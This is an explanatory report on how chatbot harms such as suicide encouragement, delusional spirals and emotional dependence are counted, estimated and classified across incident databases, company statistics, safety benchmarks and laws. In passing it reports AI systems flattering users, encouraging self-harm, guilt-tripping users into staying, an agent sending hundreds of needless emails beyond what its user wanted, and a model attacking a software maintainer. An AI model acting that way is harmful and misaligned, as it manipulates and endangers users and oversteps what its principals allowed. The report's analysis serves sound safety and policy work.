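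Contributors send news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, and volunteer editors group those about the same event (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025, *The AI Model Risk Catalog*). The OECD's monitor uses AI to sort clusters of news articles. Mengesha's team counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. Part of the difference may come from counting the same harm more than once. The OECD's software groups articles within a four-day window, so a death and the lawsuit that follows it months later can become two incidents.

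Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database for American cases in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD's monitor had 77 matching entries. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, three cases remained, involving four harms. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries, which the team's software estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all of these came from two entries, one about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thinking and the other about harmful chatbot characters. A total for 2025 could therefore be anywhere from four to more than 100,000, depending on the database and the counting rule.

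Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, points out that people report more incidents when AI is in the news and may report fewer once its failures become routine. A count can also rise simply because more people use the product.

Reliance on the press affects whose harms are recorded. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, it over-represents large, English-speaking AI companies. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children and found that all of them were reported by someone other than a child, such as a journalist or a regulator.

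Slow harms are probably the largest gap in incident databases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that databases usually define an incident as a single event, but a teenager may stop seeing friends gradually, with no single date to record. On the AI Incident Database's site, software has sorted 988 incidents into seven broad areas of risk. The area that covers emotional dependence is not among the five largest, which together hold 948 incidents. Part of the reason is that many of the incidents predate popular chatbots.

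Incident databases are much better at showing that a kind of harm exists than at showing how common it is. Rao and colleagues compared recorded incidents with the risks that developers and academic researchers had written about. Both groups had paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common in the database.

### A study that became an incident

The OECD's monitor counts the harms described in Moore and colleagues' study of 19 people's chat logs as an incident, in an entry titled *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions*. AI wrote both the entry's summary and its explanation of why the study qualifies. The explanation is that the chatbots' behaviour "has materially contributed to these harms", which include suicide, violence and the break-up of families.

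A count of entries would treat this one as a single incident, although the logs came from 19 people who had trouble at different times. Some of them may also appear in other entries, through news reports or lawsuits. According to the summary, chatbots "often encouraged or facilitated self-harm", but Moore's team found that they did so after only about a tenth of suicidal messages, and without a comparison group the study can't support such a firm statement about cause. The OECD warns that the monitor's contents don't represent its official views. The entry is useful for finding the study, but it shouldn't be counted as a single case of harm.

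### Lawsuits, complaints and medical records

A lawsuit can reveal far more about a single case, because a court can order a company to hand over messages and internal documents. But people sue only if they know what harmed them, can find a lawyer and are willing to make what happened public. A settlement like Megan Garcia's can also end a case before the public sees most of the evidence. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns against treating an alleged harm as one that has happened, so the 33 coordinated cases in California should be counted as claims rather than confirmed harms.

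*Wired* reported in October 2025 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT between January 2023 and August 2025. Most concerned everyday matters such as subscriptions, but a few described delusions or paranoia. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so the number of complaints probably depends more on who thinks of writing to the FTC than on how common the problems are.

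Companies have few legal duties to report harm. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems and the most powerful general models, but nobody has to combine or publish those reports. California's law on advanced AI and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 apply to a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control.

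Clinical records contain diagnoses by people who usually have no stake in a lawsuit, and a hospital can follow what happens to the patient. But staff may not ask about chatbots, as in the Danish study of psychiatric patients, and the notes rarely contain the conversation. The chatbot company has the conversation but usually doesn't know what happened to the user.

### Tests with simulated users

Testers can look for failures before anyone gets hurt, but the results depend heavily on the kind of test. In late 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on single messages that showed a clear risk of self-harm, and it responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, compared with 97.2% for its predecessor, Opus 4.1. In longer simulated conversations Opus 4.5 scored 86% and Opus 4.1 scored 56%, a much larger difference than in the single-message test.

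Anthropic's tests for sycophancy differed even more in their results. When another Claude model played the user, Opus 4.5 scored at least 70% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1. But when Anthropic had Opus 4.5 continue real conversations in which an earlier model may have been sycophantic, it corrected course only 10% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time.

Outsiders can run such tests without a company's permission. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute posed as teenagers and sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, some before and some after OpenAI launched a teenage version in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. The testers also talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than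 a dozen accounts newly linked to a parent's, and the parent received no alert. Only accounts with weeks of such conversations triggered one.

According to ifeng's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough. New test accounts also differ from those of teenagers who have used ChatGPT for years, so the results may not show how alerts work for established users. The results are still a concern for parents who link an account because their child is already in trouble.

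### What OpenAI found in its users' conversations

Only the company that runs a chatbot can search all of its users' conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, estimated how many people showed signs of three kinds of distress in a given week. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users. The last two columns give the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards in difficult test conversations, before and after it updated GPT-5 on October 3.

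| Signs in the conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of users | Share of messages | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

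The three groups of users overlap, so their numbers can't be added together. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs, which the user figure leaves out.

An automated grader scored more than 1,000 conversations for each kind of distress. OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). This makes the improvement look larger, because a new model that failed just as often, but in different cases, would still score better on the cases its predecessor handled badly. On two older sets of self-harm tests, the scores rose from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%.

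OpenAI warned that error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary use, but ABC7 News reported in *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* that the company admitted ChatGPT fails to direct people to helplines 9% of the time. That figure appears to be the 91% test score subtracted from 100%. For real conversations, OpenAI gave only relative changes. It estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% less common for suicide and for psychosis or mania, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance.

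Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies. They found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o in conversations about severe mental illness, 52% fewer for suicide and 42% fewer for emotional reliance. But they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of their judgements. Two clinicians rejecting replies at random would agree 50% of the time if each rejected half, and 68% of the time if each rejected a fifth. In the second case, 71% would be little better than chance. A score of 92% from an automated grader therefore shows that the model closely follows OpenAI's rules, but experts often disagree about what a good reply to these questions is.

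OpenAI also cautioned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates a great deal. The company called the figures its best current estimates, said they might change materially, and warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

### Later estimates

NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still relied on the October 2025 data in September 2026. If 0.15% of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT weekly by November 2026 showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1.8 million people. But the share may have changed as the users and the model changed.

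*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude using software that described patterns without showing researchers the raw chats. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The researchers usually couldn't see whether anyone came to harm. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's because they cover a different kind of risk and are shares of conversations, not users. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and each person had ten a week, about 1% of users would have at least one harmful conversation that week.

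Conversations with at least a moderate potential for this kind of harm became more common in Claude users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma's team couldn't tell whether the model had changed or different people had started sending feedback. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, just as OpenAI's trial users had liked the flattering GPT-4o update.

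Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's figures to estimate national totals for the United States. They estimated that users had 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm with chatbots in 2024, with bad responses in 2.4 million of them, and 12 million in 2025, with bad responses in 4 million. The number of bad responses therefore rose, while their share fell from 60% to 33%. But the team took the failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, so both totals for bad responses are probably far too high. The fall in their share is more believable, if the tests exaggerated failure by a similar amount in both years.

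### Why most alerts could be wrong

A company may be able to estimate how many of its users are in danger without being able to identify them accurately enough to call for help for each one. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.15% of 800 million weekly users are at risk, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag about 1.1 million users and wrongly flag about 8 million.

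- Of the 1.2 million people at risk, the classifier flags 1.08 million and misses 120,000.
- Of the other 798.8 million, it wrongly flags about 8 million.
- Only 1.08 million of the roughly 9.07 million alerts are right, or about 12%.

The classifier wrongly flags very few people who are not at risk, but there are 666 such people for every person at risk. OpenAI makes the same point using the example of a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

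A stricter threshold reduces false alerts but misses more people at risk. If the classifier caught only half of those at risk and wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, it would produce 600,000 true alerts and about 400,000 false ones. About 60% of alerts would be correct, but the system would miss 600,000 people. Human review can remove false alerts without raising the threshold, but if each of the 9.07 million alerts in the first example took five minutes to review, the company would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers.

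The same problem affects the estimates themselves. In the first example the classifier flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true share. Analysts can correct for this if they know the error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

With the right error rates, the formula gives 0.15%. If the analysts thought the false-positive rate was 1.1% instead of 1%, they would get about 0.04%. An error of a tenth of a percentage point would leave about three-quarters of the people at risk out of the estimate, which is why OpenAI's caution about small differences in measurement deserves to be taken seriously.

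### Whom to alert

The more harm a mistaken response to an alert could do, the more certain a company should be before it acts. An alert that is right 12% of the time may be good enough for showing someone a helpline number. Anthropic's classifier, for example, flags fictional stories about suicide as well as real distress, but a novelist who sees an unnecessary helpline banner loses almost nothing. A message to a relative can do more damage, because it may reveal something the user wanted to keep private, and sometimes the relative is the person the user is afraid of. A mistaken visit from armed police can be dangerous in itself.

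Even a correct alert doesn't predict whether someone will die by suicide. OpenAI's category covers people who write about planning or intending suicide, and most people with suicidal thoughts do not kill themselves. A system that waits for evidence to build up over weeks, as ChatGPT's parental alerts appeared to in the institute's tests, should make fewer mistakes but will react slowly when a teenager writes something alarming on the first day.

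Failing to alert anyone can also have terrible consequences. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for not telling the authorities about the ChatGPT conversations of the person who carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge that February (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province alleges that OpenAI flagged the account in June 2025 and chose not to contact the police. OpenAI has said that it banned the account but saw no credible or imminent plan, its threshold for a referral. No court has yet held an AI company to a duty to warn the police (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). To judge OpenAI's decision fairly, a court would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 and led to no violence, because a flagged account looks like an obvious warning after a shooting.

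OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but gave no breakdown of them (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026) and no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). The number of referrals could rise because more users are dangerous or because OpenAI has lowered its threshold for making them. The company plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. These would be much more informative if they showed how many accounts its systems flagged and its staff reviewed, and how many referrals the police thought justified.

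### The privacy cost of scanning

Software has to scan every user's messages to find the 0.15%. Most users will never notice, but those who know that a reviewer might read a conversation may avoid writing about suicide, abuse or an affair, and the people who most need help could be among the first to stop.

Counting people at risk requires much less surveillance than intervening to help them. A random sample of one million users would include about 1,500 people at risk, with a sampling error of about 5% either way. Analysts could remove names before starting and wouldn't need to scan anyone outside the sample. An alert system has to cover everyone and be able to identify the person it flags. A company can therefore publish good statistics about distress without monitoring every user, so the need for research doesn't by itself justify an alert system.

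### Did the chatbot cause the distress?

Neither OpenAI's percentages nor Altman's earlier estimate of deaths among ChatGPT's users can show whether the chatbot harms people, helps them or has no effect. About 5% of American adults say in the government's national health survey that they seriously thought about suicide in the past year, so any product with a billion users will have many suicidal users.

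A randomised trial could distinguish between these possibilities, but the trials so far have been far too small to detect deaths. One trial, by MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. If 15 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year, 80 trials of that size and length would be expected to record fewer than one suicide in total. A trial would need to follow about 2.4 million people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of a safeguard that prevented a fifth of suicides.

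OpenAI has enough users for that, but no university could do it alone. A smaller trial could measure more common outcomes, such as emergency department visits or whether people contacted a helpline after ChatGPT suggested it.

Researchers can also use changes that companies make for other reasons. When Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025, 17-year-olds lost access and 18-year-olds kept it. If the 17-year-olds' mental health then improved more than the 18-year-olds', the chats had plausibly been harming them, as long as nothing else changed at 18. Researchers can also compare the same person's weeks of heavy and light use, which rules out lasting differences between people, such as a family history of illness. A bad week could still have led to the heavy use, so they would have to check which came first.

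All of these designs need information about what happened to people outside the chat. OpenAI could estimate how many users wrote about suicide in October 2025, but learning how many later went to hospital would require linking accounts to medical records. An independent body could link them with users' consent and give researchers only the combined results. However, people who agree to such a study may differ from those who refuse.

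## How safety frameworks classify these harms

Organisations that count harms group them in different ways. Bowen Wan, for example, died after she stopped taking her epilepsy medicine. A researcher who sorts harms by cause would ask whether the chatbot, its user or its maker caused her death. One who sorts by damage would group it with other deaths, and one who sorts by the person affected would group it with other harms to users. A company that sorts by content would file the conversation under medical advice. A regulator that sorts by severity would put the death among the gravest incidents, regardless of what the chatbot had written.

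A harm taxonomy is a list of kinds of harm with rules for deciding where an event belongs. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into 24 kinds. The average framework covered only eight of these, so a company that checks its product against a single framework may overlook two-thirds of them.

### Sorting by cause

The AI Risk Repository, based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), classifies each risk in two ways. One is a causal scheme, which records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the risk arose before or after the system's release. An outcome counts as intentional if someone pursuing a goal expected it, even without malice.

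The repository's other scheme sorts risks into seven domains. It is based on a list of language-model risks that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021. According to Rao and colleagues, the MIT team kept DeepMind's six groups with small changes and added a seventh for the failures and limitations of AI systems. The causal questions come from a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy.

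Emotional dependence falls under "overreliance and unsafe use" in the human-computer interaction domain. That heading also covers treating a chatbot as a person, trusting it too much and relying on it in a medical emergency. It therefore includes both a teenager in love with a chatbot character and a man who asks a chatbot about his chest pain, although they need very different safeguards.

In the frameworks that Slattery's team studied, 42% of risks came from AI systems and 38% from human decisions. Most of the rest went under "other", which includes risks from the interaction between the two. But software that applied the causal scheme to 988 real incidents in the AI Incident Database put only eight under "other". The database's definition of "other" doesn't mention interaction, which may explain part of the difference. A delusional spiral, which a user and a chatbot build together, fits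 the 2026 definition of "other" but doesn't clearly fit the database's.

The numbering also differs between the 2026 paper and the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* Subdomain 4.3 covers fraud, manipulation and humiliating sexual images in the paper, but cyberattacks and weapons on the website. A researcher who recorded only the number could misclassify Grok's sexual images under cyberattacks and weapons.

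The repository doesn't rate how likely or severe a risk is, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would classify new risks the same way. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the repository's own risks into the seven domains, and it agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. Many of the disagreements involved risks that could reasonably go in more than one domain.

### Sorting by damage or by the person affected

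Abercrombie and colleagues sort harms by the damage done into nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. These contain 69 specific harms, and one incident can involve several. This approach suits the people affected because they know what harm occurred, such as a death in the family, long before anyone knows whether the model or a filter failed.

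Annotators also mark each harm as "actual" or "potential". A harm counts as actual if public sources explicitly state that it occurred. This rule is hard to apply to lawsuits, where a death may be undisputed but its link to a chatbot only alleged.

Some definitions are surprising. "Self-harm" means seeking out or sharing hurtful content about oneself, so a suicide belongs under "loss of life". "Sexualisation" means sexual interest in a technology, which describes some users of companion chatbots but not the women whom Grok users digitally undressed. The working group tested its list with more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, but nobody outside the group had tried the list when it was published in 2024.

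*AI Harmonics* classifies harms mainly by who is affected (users, subjects or the general public), but few other frameworks do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes close in one category of its generative AI profile, a guide for organisations that build or use generative AI. The category, "human-AI configuration", covers people who treat an AI system as human, rely on it too much, become emotionally entangled with it or, conversely, are unreasonably averse to algorithms.

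*NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists 11 other risks, which follow no single principle. Some are kinds of content, such as violent or degrading material, while others include weak security and environmental damage. NIST calls a model's fluent falsehoods "confabulation". The profile dates from July 2024 and accompanies a broader, voluntary framework for companies. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency is revising version 1.0 of that framework.

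### Sorting by content

Companies that test chatbots usually sort by content, because a tester can read a reply but can't see what happens to the person who receives it. MLCommons, a nonprofit whose members include many AI companies, runs a widely used set of tests called AILuminate. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, divide dangerous content into 12 hazard categories:

- **Physical hazards:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
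- **Nonphysical hazards:** nonviolent crimes, defamation, hate, privacy and intellectual property.
- **Contextual hazards,** which matter in some products but not others: sexual content and specialised advice.

For the official test, MLCommons sends a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts, 1,000 for each category. A group of AI models then judges whether each reply breaks the rules. A reply may describe suicide, for example, but may not enable, encourage or endorse it.

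All the grades except the top one depend on how often a chatbot breaks the rules compared with a reference, which is based on some of the safest smaller open models. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, a "Good" chatbot breaks the rules between 0.5 and 1.5 times as often as the reference. For example, a chatbot that fails on 1% of prompts is "Good" if the reference also fails on 1%, but it drops to "Fair" if a better reference later fails on only 0.5%. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a failure rate under 0.1%, or fewer than 12 failures in 12,000 prompts, regardless of the reference.

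Ghosh and colleagues state that they did not develop the categories to assess the risk of actual harm. A good grade for specialised advice, for example, shows little about whether the advice would hurt someone. A reply about medicine, money, law or voting passes if it carries a disclaimer, and the judges ignore whether it is accurate. A chatbot can therefore pass after giving the wrong polling place with a disclaimer, and fail after giving the right one without a disclaimer or an official link. A plan for stopping an epilepsy medicine could also pass if it told the user to consult a doctor and didn't call the plan safe. The rule is meant to be practical, since anyone can spot a disclaimer but only an expert can check the medicine.

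### Sorting by severity

The OECD's 2024 definitions separate incidents from hazards and also grade incidents by severity. An incident can involve harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A death or serious injury makes an incident "serious", and a serious incident that disrupts a community, perhaps beyond its ability to cope, is a "disaster".

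MLCommons uses "hazard" to mean a category of content, while the OECD uses it to mean an event. For MLCommons, defamation is a hazard whether or not any chatbot has defamed anyone.

The EU's AI Act has a similar definition of a serious incident, which covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also covers breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so an incident can qualify even if nobody is physically hurt.

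### The eight cases in three frameworks

The table classifies the eight cases under three sets of published definitions, assuming for this purpose that the allegations are true. Readers could reasonably classify several cases differently.

| Case | Domain (Slattery and colleagues) | Damage (Abercrombie and colleagues) | Content (Ghosh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and suicidal users | Toxic content; overreliance | Physical | Suicide and self-harm |
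| Delusional spirals | Overreliance; false information | Psychological; physical | None for the delusion; violent crimes if a reply encourages them |
| Companion chatbots | Overreliance | Psychological | Sexual content; none for dependence |
| Wrong advice | False information; overreliance | Physical; financial | Specialised advice |
| False accusations | Unequal performance; false information | Human rights; reputational | Defamation; none for face recognition |
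| Grok's sexual images | Fraud and targeted manipulation; toxic content | Psychological; human rights | Sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation |
| Driverless taxis | Lack of capability or robustness | Physical | None |
| Personal agents | Lack of robustness; privacy; security | Human rights; financial | Privacy; none for a mistaken action |

The Cruise collision is the easiest case to classify by cause and damage, but it has no content category because the car generated no text. Adam Raine's death has an obvious content category, but its MIT domain depends on whether one blames particular replies or months of reliance on the chatbot.

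Delusional spirals fit poorly in all three frameworks because none has a category for delusions. A message that calls a user's physics theory revolutionary, for example, breaks none of AILuminate's 12 rules. Harms from companion chatbots are hard to classify for a similar reason, since a message like "I missed you" is harmless content.

Cases of wrong advice fall into different categories. Wan died, while Jake Moffatt lost the difference between two air fares, and his question about a refund may not count as financial advice. Cases of false accusation also fall into different categories, since Rite Aid's customers and Arve Hjalmar Holmen have little in common except that a system wrongly linked them to crime.

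Grok's images closely match the descriptions of sexual crimes, but AILuminate's standard safety test evaluates text rather than images. An agent that sends 300 needless emails fits several MIT categories, but none of them mentions acting beyond what the user wanted. The closest category, lack of robustness, also covers a car that misreads a construction site.

### Misuse or malfunction?

Many frameworks start by separating misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a system to do harm, from malfunction, in which the system fails to work as its maker intended. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about 30 governments, has a category for each.

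Classifying a harm as misuse or malfunction affects who gets the blame and what changes. A company can respond to misuse by banning the user, but it has to fix the product if the harm is a malfunction. OpenAI lists "misuse" among the causes of any harm to Adam Raine, while his parents say the same conversations resulted from a defective design. Both labels applied to Grok's images, and treating them as a malfunction led to the more effective remedy.

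A companion chatbot that keeps a lonely teenager talking for hours fits neither "misuse" nor "malfunction", because nobody has misused it and it works as designed. MIT's classification by intent is more helpful here. If the company expected users to chat longer when the chatbot made them feel guilty for saying goodbye, the extra chatting was intentional. Whether the resulting dependence was also intentional depends on what the company knew, and its internal documents would be the best evidence of that.

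### Who must report a harm

Whether a company has to report a harm to anyone outside it depends on how the law classifies the harm. In the United States, driverless-car companies must report crashes to a federal regulator, but chatbot companies have no comparable duty when a user dies.

The EU's AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems. That duty would cover face recognition of the kind Rite Aid used, so throwing out a misidentified shopper could be reportable if it breached her fundamental rights. However, the EU has postponed its rules for most high-risk systems until December 2027. General chatbots aren't normally high-risk, and separate vehicle laws cover driverless cars.

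Makers of the most powerful general models already have a reporting duty. As Gipiškis and colleagues explain, the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The EU's code of practice for these models gives developers up to ten days to report a death once they have reason to suspect that their model caused it. Because the duty depends on the model rather than the severity of the harm, a companion app running on a small model could be involved in the same kind of death without anyone having to report it under this rule.

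### Which tests a company runs

Harms often go untested unless they have their own content category. AILuminate's standard test evaluates one reply to one prompt, so it can't detect dependence or a delusion that builds up over weeks. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, by May 2026 the organisation had added French and Chinese tests and attempts to trick models into breaking their rules. It still used the same number of hazard categories.

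Newer tests focus on similar behaviour. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that combines five evaluations to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. A chatbot could pass AILuminate by refusing everything, and the new index fixes that weakness by rewarding useful answers. But Wan's alleged requests for help with her medicine didn't look like an attempt to cause harm, and a test of refusals may not include any like them.

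Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, compared 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between the models: how strictly they refuse, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. Eight benchmarks therefore give a company much less than eight times the information of one. A company worried about emotional dependence would learn more from a test of long conversations than from a ninth benchmark of the same kind.

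Tests of personal agents are at an earlier stage. MLCommons (2025) asked what evidence a manager would need before launching an agent that could place an order or issue a refund. MLCommons (2026) published a draft scale for judging how mature such tests are, starting at "research grade". Dots went on sale that September, while this work was under way.

### Which law applies

The AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025 and carries the same maximum fines as its ban on undressing tools. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. That choice must also cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people because of their age, disability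 or social or economic situation.

A company can break the manipulation ban without meaning to distort anyone's behaviour, because the law covers techniques with that "objective" or that "effect". The European Commission's guidelines add that a system may learn to manipulate during training, including from human feedback. This could make the ban relevant to sycophancy, which can also develop from human feedback.

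Proving a violation would still be hard. Companion apps that make users feel guilty for leaving do use a manipulative technique, but a few extra minutes of chat is hardly significant harm. The death of Thongbue Wongbandue, who fell after setting out to meet Meta's chatbot "Big sis Billie", is a stronger example. If it had happened in the EU, a regulator would have had evidence that he was deceived, decided to go and died, although Meta could argue that nobody could have expected the fall.

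Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a narrower rule that bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intention of encouraging suicide, violence or crime. Few chatbot cases would meet that test, because the families mostly allege carelessness or bad design. The law also offers a defence to a company that finds a violation through its own review and substantially follows NIST's voluntary generative AI profile or a similar framework.

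### Where developers' own frameworks draw the line

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities would lead them to delay a model or add protections. The frameworks mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control or speed up AI research. Their thresholds are set for harms far larger than an injury to one person.

| Rule | Smallest harm to people that meets it |
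|---|---|
| "Serious incident" in the EU's AI Act | One death, or serious harm to one person's health |
| "Catastrophic risk" in California's law on advanced AI | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident |
| "Severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands of people |

California's rules also set a threshold of $1 billion in financial damage, and OpenAI's set one of hundreds of billions of dollars. Developers instead address harm to one person in their usage policies, which tell customers what they may do, in specifications of how the model should behave, and in routine safety tests. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard tests for its new models.

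There are good reasons for this division. A company can't wait for an engineered epidemic before fixing its model, so it needs to decide beforehand which abilities are too dangerous. It can often reduce smaller harms after release, as Waymo does when it corrects its whole fleet. The two kinds of harm also require different expertise, since a specialist in viruses has no particular insight into a lonely teenager. And a product with a billion users will be involved in some injuries, so a rule against releasing anything that might hurt someone would block every release.

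But a threshold for single disasters can miss separate harms that add up to a larger total. Suppose a flaw in a chatbot caused one extra death a year for every ten million users. With 1.2 billion users, 120 people would die each year, more than twice California's threshold. Because each death would be a separate incident, the flaw would never count as a catastrophic risk.

California requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and follow it, but a company can usually change its rules for conversations about suicide whenever it likes. The Raine family's complaint about OpenAI's Model Spec concerns such a change.

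Researchers have split along similar lines. AI ethics has long studied harms such as discrimination, while AI safety tends to anticipate risks from more capable systems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields. An AI model rated 95.4% of the papers as not engaging seriously with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that dividing the work can help groups with different priorities form a coalition, but warn that problems between the fields get missed. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software maintainer is one of those problems. It affected one person, but researchers into catastrophic risk also worry about a model that carries out an attack it elsewhere describes as harmful.

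Manipulation has begun to appear in both kinds of framework. Google DeepMind added it to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and the EU's code of practice lists it as one of four systemic risks, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and left it to its usage policies and Model Spec.

Even the frameworks that include manipulation focus on its large-scale effects. Google DeepMind's threshold requires severe harm from systematic changes to people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The EU's code refers to manipulation of large populations and powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that convinced one man that his mother was poisoning him would meet neither description, although a test of its ability to manipulate people might reveal the same weakness. Developers could keep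 their high thresholds for catastrophe and still stop a launch over a bad result on sycophancy or emotional reliance. OpenAI promised something close to this after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update.
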